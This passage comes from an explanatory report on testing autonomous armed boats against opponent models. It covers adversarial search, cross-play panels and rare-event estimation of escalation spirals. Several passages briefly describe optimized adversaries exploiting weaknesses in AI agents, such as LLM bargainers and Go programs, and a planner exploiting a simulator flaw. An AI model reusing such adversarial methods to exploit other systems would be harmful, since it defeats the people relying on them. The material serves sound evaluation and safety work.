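Large differences between the targets also did not show against the ordinary opponent. The model GPT-OSS-120B ranked as the second-best bargainer of the six when judged by how little GPT-5.2 earned from each at first, but it was the worst against the optimized opponent. A navy that compared two candidate boats against one mild South could choose the wrong boat for the same reason.

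The experimenters then turned the worst games into a few written rules for each target. With these rules, GPT-OSS-120B went from an average loss of 25 to an average profit of 7. But they measured these gains against the attacker that had produced the games, and this kind of test made the Go defenses look better than they were. Their evidence from newly optimized attackers, which they describe as preliminary, was favorable in most settings, though a minority of cases needed further rounds of training.

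This case is closer to a standoff than Go is, since both sides have something to lose from a breakdown. The boats do not exchange persuasive messages, so the particular tricks may not matter. It is still useful for a tester to know that an opponent with an ordinary motive, and no instruction to cause a failure, exposed weaknesses that a less determined opponent with the same motive did not.

### Opponents that learn during the test

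A result can also go out of date while the tester is collecting it. *Sequential Selection against an Adaptive Opponent* (Lyu and Xu, 2026) studies a player who tries a strategy in practice games, decides when to stop, and then chooses whether to use it once more. The opponent watches the practice games and may change after any of them. Suppose one opponent never changes, while another behaves identically for 100 games and then fixes its weakness. After game 100, the player has the same evidence about both opponents, but the strategy works only against the first.

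Lyu and Xu proved that a player cannot reliably solve this problem by using only the visible results to decide when to stop. The opponent can work out when the player will stop, then change its behavior just before the game that counts. The player therefore has to let a secret random number help decide the stopping time. With this protection, reducing the tolerated error from 5% to 1% requires about five times as many practice games in the worst case. If the player knew that the opponent never changed, the same reduction would require only about 50% more.

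In one simulation, a strategy's chance of winning dropped after its 100th win and again after its 100,000th, and the player wanted a strategy that would win at least 60% of the time. The new method correctly chose such a strategy in 97.1% of runs, compared with 53.3% for a standard statistical test, which assumes that the odds stay fixed.

A more realistic test used records of 21 people playing rock-paper-scissors against a bot that learns its opponent's habits. The method took over from each person after 100 rounds and looked for a strategy with at least a 55% chance of winning the next round. With up to 80 more rounds, it succeeded in 8.8% of replays, compared with 4.8% for the standard test. With up to 200, it succeeded in only 1.6%. The higher limit lengthened its first check from two rounds to 32, which gave the bot time to learn the strategy.

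Simulation avoids part of this problem, because North can run a million encounters without the real South learning anything from them. But if North approves new software after exactly 50 quiet encounters on sea patrols, and South knows this, South can behave predictably for those 50 and then change its rules. Randomizing the length of the trial would make that harder, though this is an inference from the games, and no navy appears to have published such a test.

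### Replaying a failure against other opponents

When a search finds a runaway engagement, the simplest check is to swap in a different South and keep everything else the same. The tester needs a *panel*, a set of opponent models that differ in ways that might change the result. Each model should be run from the same starting position with the same sensor errors and delays, recorded as physical quantities, such as a speed reading 4 knots too high for two seconds.

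The substitute has to react to the other side's moves because, as Qin and colleagues point out, a fixed list of moves fails once the other side does something different. Replaying South's recorded moves could make a good repair look useless. If North's engineers stopped their boat from switching on its radar, the replay would still make South fire at the 74th second, although the real South would have had no reason to shoot.

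If the failure disappears when the opponent is swapped, the tester should run a short new search against the substitute before dismissing the failure. A Go adversary went from winning no games to winning 92% after some extra training, so a single replay without the failure is weak evidence that the underlying weakness is gone. It helps to report both the replay result and the worst failure that the new search finds.

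The size of the failure also matters. Qin and colleagues proved that a failure persists when the tested system changes slightly, provided that the failure exceeds the failure threshold by more than the change can shift the outcome at any step. The same reasoning should apply to small changes in the opponent. For example, if North's radar switches on when vessels turn toward it at 15 knots or more, and South's vessels turned at 25 knots in the original failure, they would still trigger the radar at 20. The guarantee does not hold if the change makes one side follow a different rule, for instance if the new South does not shoot at radars.

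Their own experiments show that such robustness can be narrow. In their grid chase, the pursuer did slightly better against targets that moved faster than the one it had trained against, catching them from 72.5% of starting positions. It also coped with a slightly larger grid but usually failed on the ten-by-ten grid.

### Cross-play tables and boundaries

Panels are more informative when the tester also has several versions of North's software. In a *cross-play table*, each row is a version of North, each column is a version of South, and each cell gives the number of runaway engagements per thousand encounters. High numbers throughout a column suggest that that version of South would be dangerous against nearly any opponent, while high numbers throughout a row suggest a fault in that version of North. If only one cell is high, the problem is probably specific to that pairing.

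Tseng and colleagues made such a table for their nine rounds of training. Both defenders and attackers usually beat opponents from earlier rounds. The defenders' results against old attackers alone would have suggested steady improvement, but the new attacker, which was not part of those rounds, showed how much weakness remained. North's table should therefore include a column for a South trained from scratch against each new version of the boat.

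*GARIP* (2026) uses a similar measure for game-playing programs. It freezes a program, trains a new opponent against it, and records how often that opponent wins. The tests include board games partly because a program cannot look robust in them just by being passive. A boat could look robust that way, because if North's new software runs away from every unidentified vessel, it will score well with every South but never inspect anything. The table therefore needs a second number in each cell, such as the share of inspections the boat completed.

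A panel samples a few opponents, whereas *boundary mapping* finds where one kind of opponent becomes dangerous. The tester changes one of South's settings until the result switches between peace and gunfire. Suppose South's effective gain could be anywhere from 0.5 to 1.3. The tester tries 0.9, sees no spiral, and next tries 1.1. Each run halves the remaining range, so seven runs locate the boundary, here 0.926, to within 0.01. This works if there is only one boundary and the outcome is not random. With random sensor errors, each of the seven steps might need thousands of runs, and with several settings the boundary becomes a surface that takes far more runs to trace.

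A boundary is often more useful to analysts than a percentage, because they only need to agree on whether South's gain is above or below 0.926, not on how likely each gain is. If their best estimate is 0.6, even a large error would not change the answer, but if it is 0.9, an error of 3% would.

### Searching for the difference that matters

Instead of finding failures first and swapping opponents later, a search could do both at once. A tester could adapt differential stress testing, which the aviation researchers used to compare two collision-avoidance systems, by putting the same North in both simulators, with South A in one and South B in the other. This design is an inference from their work. Using the bonus $R_W$ for a runaway engagement and the shortfall $m$ for an encounter that stops short of one, the search would maximize

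$$G = (R_W \text{ or } -m_A) - (R_W \text{ or } -m_B) + \sum_t \log p_t.$$

Both simulators receive the same sensor errors and delays, whose probabilities are $p_t$. The search scores highest when North fights South A but does not fight South B, under conditions that are not too improbable. If A and B represent two theories about the real South, the search finds the encounter in which the choice of theory matters most, so analysts would know what to find out next.

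Changing the minus sign between the two brackets to a plus directs the search toward conditions under which North fights both. Those failures are good candidates for repair because engineers can start on them before analysts settle which theory is right.

### Three failures and four opponents

An invented example shows how to read the results of such tests. North's boat switches on its radar when a vessel appears to turn toward it at 15 knots or more, and leaves it on for six seconds. The testers have built four models of South:

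| Model of South | Distance at which it reacts | Speed as North reads it | Fires after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted from doctrine | 3 miles | 25 knots | 2 seconds of radar |
| Learned from records | 3 miles | 18 knots | 10 seconds of radar |
| Trained to win | 2 miles | 20 knots | 1 second of radar |
| Searched for the worst case | 5 miles | 16 knots | 5 seconds of radar |

The worst-case South really moves at 10 knots, but it weaves in a way that makes North's tracking software overestimate its speed. The search has found failure 1 with the doctrine script, failure 2 with the model learned from records, and failure 3 with the worst-case model. The testers replay each one against all four:

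| Failure | Doctrine | Records | Trained to win | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. North closes to one mile, with no malfunction | gunfire | peace | gunfire | gunfire |
| 2. The same, but North's radar sticks on for 12 seconds | gunfire | gunfire | gunfire | gunfire |
| 3. North passes five miles away, with no malfunction | peace | peace | peace | gunfire |

Failure 2 occurs with every opponent, but only after an equipment fault. If the radar sticks once in 10,000 uses, this failure could be much rarer than failure 1, which needs no fault. Agreement across a panel of opponents shows how little a failure depends on South, but it doesn't measure how often the failure's other causes occur.

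Failure 1 is the most worrying. Its one peaceful result depends on a ten-second delay before firing in the model learned from records, and those records contain no case of a radar lock. By varying the delay, the testers would find that any version of South that blocks at 15 knots or more and fires within six seconds produces the same fight. The analysts could then ask whether South's rules fit that description.

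Failure 3 occurs with only one opponent model. A short new search, which can change the sensor errors but not the five-mile distance, finds no failures with the other three because none of them reacts that far away. Failure 3 is therefore a poor prediction of what South will do. But North's tracking software reads 10 knots as 16 no matter who is weaving, and the engineers can confirm this without a model of South. An enemy who discovered the flaw could exploit it deliberately, as people did with the ring trick in Go.

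The panel also helps testers check repairs. If the engineers cut the radar's normal time from six seconds to three, the worst-case South, which waits five seconds, no longer fires in failure 1 or failure 3. But the doctrine script and the South trained to win still fire in failure 1. The worst-case model was the worst only for the old version of North, and a tester who used it alone would have approved the repaired boat even though failure 1 can still start a fight.

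Even three results of gunfire in failure 1 may be weaker evidence than they seem. If one analyst supplied the rule about firing at radars for all of the models, the panel has tested one guess several times. A second team that has not seen the first team's models should build at least one model of South.

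## Estimating the probability of an escalation spiral

Testing against a panel of opponents can show that North's boat would fight three of four versions of South, but not whether a fight would happen on one patrol in ten or once in a century. This is because each replay starts from a position, a sensor error and a delay that the search picked for causing escalation. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) similarly point out that finding an input that makes a language model fail doesn't establish how often the failure occurs.

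Estimating how often failures occur is harder than finding one. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, note that a search can stop at a single failure, whereas an efficient estimate has to sample all the possible failures. A method that is good at finding failures can therefore be poor at estimating their probability. According to *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026), common search methods usually cover only a limited part of the conditions that lead to failure.

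### The cost of plain simulation

The simplest estimate comes from running $n$ encounters under randomly drawn conditions and dividing the number of spirals by $n$. If the true probability is $p$, the typical error, as a fraction of $p$, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{np}}.$$

Estimating a probability of 1 in 100,000 with an error of about 10% takes about 10 million runs. Those runs produce about 100 spirals, and a count of 100 typically varies by about 10. If each encounter takes one second to simulate, the job needs 116 days on one processor core, or a little under three hours on a thousand. That is practical for a single pair of systems, but testing 10 versions of North's software against 20 models of South would keep the thousand cores busy for over three weeks, and every update would require more runs. For an event with a probability of one in a billion, Yang and colleagues estimate that about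 100 billion runs are needed, which would take the thousand cores about three years for a single pair.

Running too few tests can also make a system look safer than it is. Uesato and colleagues trained a simulated humanoid to stand. After 300,000 practice episodes, it fell in about one episode in 110,000. A tester would need to run more than 300,000 random episodes to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one fall. A test of 50,000 episodes would show no falls about 63% of the time.

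### Splitting the climb into rungs

*Importance splitting* replaces one very rare event with several fairly common ones. According to *Fluctuation Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting* (2014), physicists introduced it in the 1950s, partly to study how particles pass through matter. For the two boats, the tester can use five rungs above ordinary patrolling: one boat approaches, the other blocks, a fire-control radar comes on, one side fires, and the other fires back. Let $B_k$ be the event that an encounter gets at least as far as rung $k$. An encounter that reaches rung 5 has passed all the others, so

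$$P(B_5) = P(B_1)\,P(B_2 \mid B_1)\,P(B_3 \mid B_2)\,P(B_4 \mid B_3)\,P(B_5 \mid B_4).$$

If each factor is 0.1, the product is 1 in 100,000, although no single factor is hard to measure. The procedure is as follows:

1. Simulate 4,500 encounters from ordinary patrolling. About 450 of them reach the first rung.
2. At the moment a run reaches the rung, save everything about it, including what each boat's software has in memory, and make ten copies.
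3. Continue the 4,500 copies with fresh random numbers. Stop any run in which the boats part.
4. Copy the runs that reach the next rung in the same way, and carry on to the top.
5. Divide the number of runs that reach the top by 4,500 × 10⁴, because copying has multiplied the runs tenfold on four occasions.

About 450 runs should reach the top, which gives an estimate of 450 / 45,000,000, or 1 in 100,000. *Multilevel branching splitting algorithm for estimating rare event probabilities* (Lagnoux and Lezaud, 2018) proves that such an estimate is *unbiased*, meaning it is correct on average over many repetitions.

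The figure of 4,500 comes from the required precision. With $n$ runs starting from each rung, the measured share of runs that reach the next rung has a squared relative error of $(1-0.1)/(0.1n) = 9/n$. If the errors at the five stages are independent, their squares add up to $45/n$. An overall error of 10% is a squared error of 0.01, which requires $n$ = 4,500. The five stages therefore take 22,500 partial runs in total, instead of 10 million complete ones. Lagnoux and Lezaud also find that the method is most efficient when every rung has the same probability of being reached from the one below, and when the number of copies is the inverse of that probability, here ten.

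The independence is only an approximation, because two runs may reach the blocking rung in very different situations, one with the boats three miles apart and the other with them almost touching. Lagnoux and Lezaud's formula includes an extra term for this. If half the runs that reach the blocking rung can never end in gunfire, and the other half are twice as likely as average to end in it, the variation adds as much error as a sixth rung would, and the tester needs 5,400 runs per rung. If only one run in ten can go any further, the tester needs 12,600. The method is still far more efficient than plain simulation, but the tester should repeat the whole procedure several times and measure how much the answers vary instead of relying on the 4,500 figure.

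Making too many copies causes a different problem. If 40% of runs reach each new rung and the tester makes five copies of each, the number of runs doubles at every rung. Over 20 rungs, it would grow about a million-fold. Dean and Dupuis (2007), in *Splitting for Rare Event Simulation*, regard this growth as the method's most troubling weakness and derive a condition that prevents it.

### Making the rare conditions common

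*Importance sampling* leaves the runs whole and changes the odds. The tester draws the conditions $x$ from an altered distribution $q$, under which trouble is common, instead of the realistic distribution $p$. Each spiral then counts only in proportion to how likely its conditions really are:

$$\hat{P} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,\mathbf{1}\{\text{run } i \text{ spirals}\}.$$

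The ratio $p/q$ is the run's *weight*. Suppose North's radar develops a certain fault in 1 out of 1,000 encounters, and 1% of the encounters with the fault end in a spiral. The tester makes the fault occur in half of 10,000 simulated encounters, so each run with the fault has a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002. About 50 runs spiral, so the estimate is 50 × 0.002 / 10,000, or 1 in 100,000. Plain simulation would need about 5 million runs to produce 50 spirals.

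Choosing $q$ is hard before anyone knows which conditions cause failures. Uesato and colleagues learned it from earlier versions of the same humanoid, which fell more often and so provided more examples. With the learned $q$, they needed about 15,000 episodes to estimate the failure rate to within a factor of three 95% of the time, compared with 510,000 for plain simulation. North could learn $q$ from its boat's older software, provided the old and new versions get into fights for similar reasons.

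### Routes that the tester did not expect

Both methods rely on the tester's idea of how a spiral develops. Suppose an exchange of fire can also start without the slow climb. Once in 100,000 encounters, a software fault makes South's boat shoot while both boats are patrolling, and North's boat shoots back. The true probability of an exchange of fire by either route is then 2 in 100,000.

If the program only checks whether runs reach the next rung in order, it never counts these jumps and reports half the true figure. Lagnoux and Lezaud's analysis assumes that no run can reach the top without passing every rung. A better program would count a jump whenever one occurs, and its estimate would be correct on average. This is consistent with *Unbiasedness of some generalized Adaptive Multilevel Splitting algorithms* (2015), which proves that splitting is unbiased whichever measure of progress the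 tester chooses, but also finds that the variance depends heavily on that choice. The 4,500 opening runs have only a 4% chance of including a jump, so a tester who runs the procedure once would get roughly half the true value about 96 times in 100, and a figure more than ten times too high the rest of the time.

Importance sampling can produce larger errors. Suppose that the tester's altered distribution makes the slow climb common but unintentionally makes the jump a hundred times rarer than in reality. The tester then has only a one in 2,000 chance of seeing a jump in 5,000 runs. If one did appear, its weight of 100 would raise the estimate to 0.02, a thousand times the true total. Dean and Dupuis warn that importance sampling can do much worse than plain simulation in this way, and that the instability may not show until the tester has generated a massive amount of data. Splitting causes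 smaller errors because the weight of a run can't exceed one.

The danger is greatest when the guide comes from a search that has settled on one kind of failure. In *A Method for Estimating the Probability of Extremely Rare Accidents in Complex Systems*, a paper from Boeing's research division, Romani de Oliveira and Musiak (2018) note that optimization methods usually converge on very small regions, and that neglecting the others can cause errors of many orders of magnitude. Yang and colleagues therefore prefer a guide that is too broad to one that is too narrow. Including harmless encounters wastes some runs, but leaving out an important route to failure may make the estimate worthless.

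Even when the route is known, events can follow it too quickly for splitting to work. *Bringing statistics to storylines* (Finkel and O'Gorman, 2024) describes this problem in simulated weather. Splitting works well for a hot summer, which builds up over weeks, but a rainstorm passes before the copies have had time to diverge, so they all produce nearly the same storm and copying gains nothing. Finkel and O'Gorman instead went back to a point well before the storm, made the copies there, and rejected those that no longer reached the required level. In a simple mathematical model of the atmosphere, this was about ten times as efficient as plain simulation.

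The same problem arises in the boat simulation at the top of the ladder. If South fires two seconds after a radar lock, copies of the simulation made at the lock have only four half-second steps to diverge. The tester could make the copies 20 seconds earlier, while the boats are still turning, and discard those that never reach a lock. Nobody has worked out the right lead time for armed boats, and it may differ from one event to another. *Rare event sampling for moving targets* (2025) found that the best lead time in a full climate model was about 10 days for daily rainfall and 12 for temperature. *Boosting Ensembles for Statistics of Tails at Conditionally Optimal Advance Split Times* (2025) proposes and tests rules for choosing the lead time.

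Timing can also be the whole reason that an event is rare. North's radar normally stays on for six seconds, and a South that waits ten would fire only if the radar stuck. A ladder with a single rung for "radar on" treats the first second and the ninth as equal progress. *Time-Sensitive Importance Splitting* (2025) shows that earlier ways of deriving the rungs automatically are ineffective in such cases, and offers one that takes the state of each timer into account. (A follow-up, *A Taxonomy of Distance Metrics for Time-Sensitive Importance Splitting* (2026), again stresses how strongly efficiency depends on where the thresholds lie.)

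A tester can partly guard against missed routes. Uesato and colleagues suggest running plain simulation alongside the guided method and using its answer if it finds several failures, which at worst doubles the computation. *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) combines a form of splitting with importance sampling for systems that can fail in several separate ways. A tester can also check the estimate against the failures that adaptive stress testing finds. If the search has found a spiral that starts with a sudden shot, and the estimation runs never produce one, the estimate is probably too low. This check is an inference from how the two methods work, and it can expose only the routes that the search has found.

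### Two cars, one of which can see the other

The nearest published treatment of mutual misreading is *Rare Collision Risk Estimation of Autonomous Vehicles with Multi-Agent Situation Awareness* (Zaker, Blom and colleagues, 2024), which simulates two self-driving cars in the outer lanes of a three-lane road. Both decide at the same moment to move into a free space in the middle lane. One car detects the other's position, heading, sideways speed and turn signal, but only when the other comes within a certain zone. It then takes a random time to react, typically about half a second to a second. If it calculates that a collision is ten seconds away or less, it returns to its own lane. The other car does not detect the first and continues its lane change.

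The rungs are six nested ellipses around each car, the outermost twice as large as the innermost, which fits tightly around the bodywork. A run reaches the first rung when the two outermost ellipses touch, and the cars collide when the innermost ones do. Each trial uses 100 runs. If 30 of them reach the next ellipse, the program makes three copies of each and a fourth of ten chosen at random, which brings the number back to 100. It multiplies the shares that succeeded at each stage. Zaker and colleagues averaged 100 such trials for each size of zone:

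| Size of the awareness zone, relative to the innermost ellipse | Collision probability by splitting | By plain simulation |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5825 | 1.9 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.8 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 1.6275 | 8.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 7.9 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 1.6725 | 7.6 × 10⁻⁶ | 0 |
| 1.7 | 2.9 × 10⁻⁶ | 0 |
| 1.7375 | 5.4 × 10⁻⁷ | 0 |

The two methods agree well where plain simulation found any collisions. Its estimates of zero are harder to interpret, because Zaker and colleagues do not make clear how many plain runs they used. They also report the averages of their trials but not the spread, so the precision of the smallest figures is uncertain.

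The most useful result for the boats is that a zone about 10% larger cut the risk of collision by a factor of 350. A small error in the distance at which one vehicle detects another could therefore make an estimate badly wrong, and North has to guess that distance for South's boat.

This still falls short of mutual misreading, because only one car observes the other, and its weakness is that its observations arrive late, not that it misinterprets them. The underlying framework does allow every vehicle to observe every other. To represent the encounter between North and South, a tester would have both boats observe each other and allow each to mislabel the other, for example as "attacking" when it is only blocking. Distance would no longer be enough to measure progress, because two boats can be close together without escalating.

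### Rare outputs of language models

Yang and colleagues have extended importance sampling to language models. This may become relevant if such models advise commanders or control weapons. Their method adjusts the model's parameters until a rare output becomes common, with a penalty that keeps the altered model close to the original. They then sample from the altered model and weight each output by how likely the original model was to produce it compared with the altered one.

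Most of the 319 events on which Yang and colleagues tested their method were deliberately simple, such as a particular word appearing in the next 10 to 50 tokens (words or parts of words), so that they could calculate the true probability another way. On GPT-2 Small, for words with a probability between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 million, the method needed less than one 800th of the computing that plain simulation did, including the computing used to adjust the model. After that adjustment, 128 samples typically gave an estimate within a factor of about 15 of the true probability in 95% of repetitions. Yang and colleagues report that a rival method from the same year, by Dorman and colleagues, recorded no events once the probability fell below about 1 in 100,000.

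An estimate that is off by a factor of 15 can still separate one in a million from one in a thousand. The larger limitation is that the method saved less computation when an event had several parts. The best saving was 35-fold for three given words in a set order and 11-fold for three words in any order. When such an event was fairly common, plain simulation took much less computation. A spiral between two models like those in Payne's nuclear tournament has many parts, because several provocative moves have to follow each other. The weights would multiply over every word that both sides wrote, which makes them more likely to become unstable. North would also need the parameters of South's model, or a stand-in for that model.

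### How the opponent dominates the answer

All of these methods estimate the probability of a spiral for a given South. In the five-rung example, the tester measured 0.1 at each rung and worked to get the result within 10%. Suppose that the real South is somewhat more reactive than the model, so that each rung has a probability of 0.2. The result becomes

$$0.2^5 = 0.00032,$$

or about 1 in 3,000, which is 32 times higher. If South is calmer and each probability is 0.05, the result is about 1 in 3 million. Doubling or halving one assumption about South's temperament therefore covers a range of about a thousand, next to which a sampling error of 10% is trivial. Errors at different rungs could partly cancel, but a mistake about how readily South reacts would probably push them all in the same direction.

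One way to deal with this is to average over the possible opponents. If analysts give version $j$ of South a probability $w_j$, and the chance of a spiral with that version is $p_j$, the total is

$$P = \sum_j w_j\,p_j.$$

No term in the sum can be negative, so the total is at least as large as any single term. Suppose the analysts think there is a 1% chance that South has a rule that makes one encounter in ten spiral. That version alone contributes 0.01 × 0.1, or 1 in 1,000, however safe the other versions are. If the others all have a spiral probability of 1 in 100,000, this unlikely version accounts for about 99% of the total.

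An average like this mostly reflects the analysts' doubt about which rule South follows, so it can't be treated as the rate at which spirals occur. South follows the same rule throughout a season of 1,000 encounters. There is a 1% chance that it has the dangerous rule, in which case a spiral is almost certain, and a 99% chance that it doesn't, in which case the season's risk is about 1%. The overall chance of at least one spiral in the season is therefore about 2%. Treating the average of 1 in 1,000 as an independent risk in each encounter would give about 63%.

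For the same reason, experience would quickly change the average. If South had the dangerous rule, the chance of 50 encounters without a spiral would be only about 1 in 200, so observing 50 such encounters would lower the analysts' average from 1% to about 0.005%. This holds only if South's software stays the same and the observed encounters resemble the ones that matter.

The analysts may also disagree about the 1%, in which case they can put bounds on it. If one team gives the dangerous version a probability of 0.1% and another gives it 5%, the total lies between about 1 in 9,000 and 1 in 200. If they can't agree on any probabilities at all, they can honestly report only the full range from the calmest credible South to the most dangerous one, here from 1 in 3 million to 1 in 10. A minister can't tell from such a range whether the boats are safe, but can see which assumption about South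 has the greatest effect.

### Results that a tester could defend

The safest result to report is a conditional probability, stated with its conditions. For example, if South blocks at three miles and fires after two seconds of radar, and if sensor errors are as common as in North's sea trials, about one encounter in 100,000 ends in an exchange of fire. Other people can check the calculation, and the number stays valid for those conditions even if South turns out to behave differently. The number doesn't cover deliberate deception, because it assumes ordinary sensor errors.

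Ranges over opponents are useful if the analysts can easily recalculate them when their views change. Romani de Oliveira and Musiak show how this might work for a hypothetical aircraft flying between two mountains with a faulty altimeter. Whether it crashes depends on the size of the altitude error and how long the pilot takes to notice it. Their method divides the combinations of these two values into small boxes, maps which boxes end in a crash, and adds up the probabilities of those boxes. If experts revise their assumption about pilots' reaction times, the analysts can keep the map and update the probabilities, with little new simulation. A similar map for the boats could use South's reaction distance and its delay before firing, but it would be practical for only a few settings at a time.

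A comparison between two versions of North's boat is often easier to defend than an estimate of either version's probability of an escalation spiral. Uesato and colleagues compared 50 versions of their humanoid. After 500,000 plain test episodes, 36 had never fallen, so the tests gave no basis for choosing among them. The version chosen using the guided estimates was more than three times as reliable as one chosen at random from those 36.

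A comparison is strongest when one design does better against every credible South. It then has the lower total whatever probabilities the analysts assign, so they don't need to settle their disagreement. When neither design is always better, the tester can work out which opponent would tip the balance:

| | Cautious South | Dangerous South |
|---|---|---|
| Old software | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 |
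| New software | 1 in 500,000 | 1 in 5 |

The new software prevents 8 spirals per million encounters with the cautious South but adds 100,000 per million with the dangerous one, so it is the better choice only if the chance of facing the dangerous South is below about 1 in 12,500. Analysts who can't agree on an exact figure might still agree that the chance is higher than that, in which case the navy should keep the old software.

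## Whether a simulated spiral would happen in reality

A search can find a fight that could happen only in the simulator. This is a *simulation artifact*, a result that comes from a flaw or simplification in the simulator and not from the systems it represents. Suppose the simulator handles steep waves badly and sometimes moves South's boat 15 meters forward in one half-second step. North's software would read this as a speed of about 58 knots and switch on its fire-control radar, and South's boat would fire. The log could meet every condition for a runaway engagement, even though no real boat could jump forward like that.

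### Why searches find flaws

A search looks for extreme outcomes, and flaws in a simulator often produce them. In Koren and colleagues' version of adaptive stress testing, the simulator returns only how likely the latest disturbances were and whether a failure has occurred, so the search can't distinguish failures caused by simulator flaws from those that could happen in reality.

The reward may even be higher for the false fight. In the earlier example with a bonus of 100, the best fight scored 86.9 because it needed a sensor error with a probability of 1 in 1,000. If an ordinary wave can trigger the jump, and each of the ten steps has a probability of 0.5, the false fight scores 100 − 6.9 = 93.1 and ranks first.

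Rare flaws in the simulator can dominate the results of a search. Suppose the simulator wrongly produces gunfire in one encounter out of 100,000 and correctly produces it in one out of a million. Ten of every eleven simulated fights would then be false, even though the simulator gets more than 99.99% of encounters right.

Some companies use this tendency to debug simulators. OptTek's *Stress Testing to Harden Simulation Models and Uncover "Brittle" Behavior* describes a search for the largest misses by a simulated interceptor in an area where it should have hit. The search found sudden jumps that were physically impossible, and the developers corrected the model. This is a vendor's short account of its own product, with no figures, but simulators need this kind of debugging before a search for spirals is worth much. LANTERN, the method tried in the US Air Force's simulator, assumes that others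 have already done this debugging.

### RAND's chaotic battles

Misleading results don't require a programming error. At RAND, Dewar, Gillogly and Juncosa (1991), in *Non-Monotonicity, Chaos and Combat Models*, studied a simple simulated battle in which making one side stronger could make it lose. Results like this are *non-monotonic*. A thesis at the US Naval Postgraduate School, Vinyard (2001), in *Reducing non-monotonicities in combat models*, gives the rules. A small, effective Blue force fights a larger Red one, and at each step

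$$B_{n+1} = B_n - \frac{R_n}{2048}, \qquad R_{n+1} = R_n - \frac{B_n}{512},$$

where $B$ and $R$ are the numbers of soldiers. Both sides also follow automatic rules:

| | Blue | Red |
|---|---|---|
| Calls for reinforcements | when Red has at least 4 times as many soldiers, or Blue is below 80% of its starting strength | when Red has at most 2.5 times as many soldiers, or Red is below 80% of its starting strength |
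| Withdraws | at 10 times as many, or below 70% | at 1.5 times as many, or below 70% |

Reinforcements come in blocks of 300, up to five per side, and arrive 70 steps after the call. Nothing is random.

Dewar and colleagues varied the two starting strengths. When Blue starts with 900 soldiers, Red wins only if it starts with about 2,800 or more. But when Blue starts with 450, the winner switches many times as Red's starting force grows from 700 to 1,800.

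Under these rules, extra soldiers can hurt Red by changing when each side calls for help. Ten more Red soldiers raise the ratio of Red to Blue, so Blue tends to call sooner and Red later. For example, Blue, with 450 soldiers, calls at once against 1,800 Red soldiers, exactly four times its number, but would call about four steps later against 1,790. Each arriving block of reinforcements abruptly changes the ratio, which shifts the timing of every later call and withdrawal. According to Vinyard, the record of the battle is chaotic, so a tiny difference at the start can decide who wins.

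The journal version, *Non-Monotonicity, Chaos and Combat Models* (1997), explains why this worried analysts. Few claimed their models could predict a battle, but many thought the models could show which of two weapons or plans was better. Such a comparison is unreliable if making one side stronger can cause it to lose.

### Whether the chaos belonged to war or to the model

Dewar and colleagues cautioned that the chaos might or might not resemble anything on a real battlefield. In Vinyard's account of the dispute that followed, an analyst named Cooper objected that the two sides decided to withdraw without counting their reserves. When the rule took reserves into account, the reversals disappeared. Huber and Tolk removed most of the reversals by tying decisions to the mission instead of to fixed ratios. On this view, the chaos came from unrealistic rules.

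Louer, who had seen the same problem in an Army model in 1971, recommended making the thresholds random. Allen, Gillogly and Dewar replied with an example in which random thresholds made the reversals worse. Cooper argued, however, that other rules in the example had kept the thresholds from taking effect. Lucas (1997) concluded in *A Study of Non-Monotonicity and Randomness in Combat Models* that the result depends on where analysts add randomness and how much.

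Vinyard's experiments support this. In one, making the casualty rates random reduced the measured non-monotonicity by a factor of about 10,000 on average, but some other choices increased it a hundredfold. Vinyard also varied the model's other settings and found reversals in 78 of 144 maps of the results, so they weren't limited to the starting strengths that RAND had examined. They don't seem limited to RAND's model either. *Convergence, oscillations, and chaos in a discrete model of combat* (2002) proved that chaos is possible in another model. Its analysis centers on the abrupt change when the defender withdraws.

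Cooper objected that sensible commanders don't follow such rules, but when both sides are machines, each boat does follow the thresholds in its software. If North's actual thresholds cause a reversal, the reversal reflects how North's boat really behaves. The thresholds in the model of South are still a guess, and exact casualty rates are a simplification on either side. A tester could therefore add small random variations to wind, speed and damage while leaving the boats' rules alone. A spiral that still appears is less likely to be an artifact. One that appears at 25.00 knots but not at 24.99 or 25.01 is a poor prediction of any one encounter. But many such reversals would be a warning, because nobody could say which encounters will end in gunfire.

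### Destroyed drones that still frighten attackers

*Modeling Large-Scale Adversarial Swarm Engagements using Optimal Control* (Walton, Kaminer and colleagues, 2026) shows how a search can exploit a simplification. In its simulations, a swarm attacks a valuable target, such as a ship, and a program plans the defenders' paths to maximize the target's chance of survival. The defenders can shoot attackers, and attackers steer away from nearby defenders.

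In the simplest version of the model, each defender has a probability of being alive that falls as attackers shoot at it, but it keeps repelling attackers at full strength even when that probability is close to zero. The planning program exploited this by using defenders that were almost certainly destroyed to steer the swarm away from the target. Walton and colleagues call this "ghost herding".

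They compared this version with two others. In one, a defender's influence is proportional to its probability of being alive. In the other, the defender drops out once that probability falls to 50%. The benchmark was the average of 200 runs of a random simulation that removed each drone when it was destroyed. With 2,066 attackers and 200 defenders, the simplest version greatly overestimated the target's chance of survival, while the other two came close to the benchmark.

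Walton and colleagues then calculated how many defenders would be needed against 50 attackers:

| How the model treats losses | Attackers' weapons reach 10% farther | Defenders' weapons reach 10% farther |
|---|---|---|
| Destroyed defenders still repel attackers | 21 | 21 |
| Influence shrinks with the chance of being alive | 52 | 37 |
| Defenders drop out at 50% | 65 | 30 |

When the attackers have the longer range, a planner who trusted the first row would send fewer than half the defenders that either of the other models requires. The first row also shows a sign of the error, because its number stays the same whichever side has the longer range, and it should change. The number does change in the other two models, but their results differ by up to 13 defenders, so removing the artifact did not settle how many are needed.

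The benchmark is a simulation, and Walton and colleagues caution that nobody has fitted its rules for movement and losses to a real battle. Although they were planning a defense rather than looking for escalation, a search for spirals could exploit the same kind of mistake in a simulator. For example, if a disabled boat's radar stayed on in the simulator, an opponent might keep firing at the boat.

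### Rebuilding the Flash Crash

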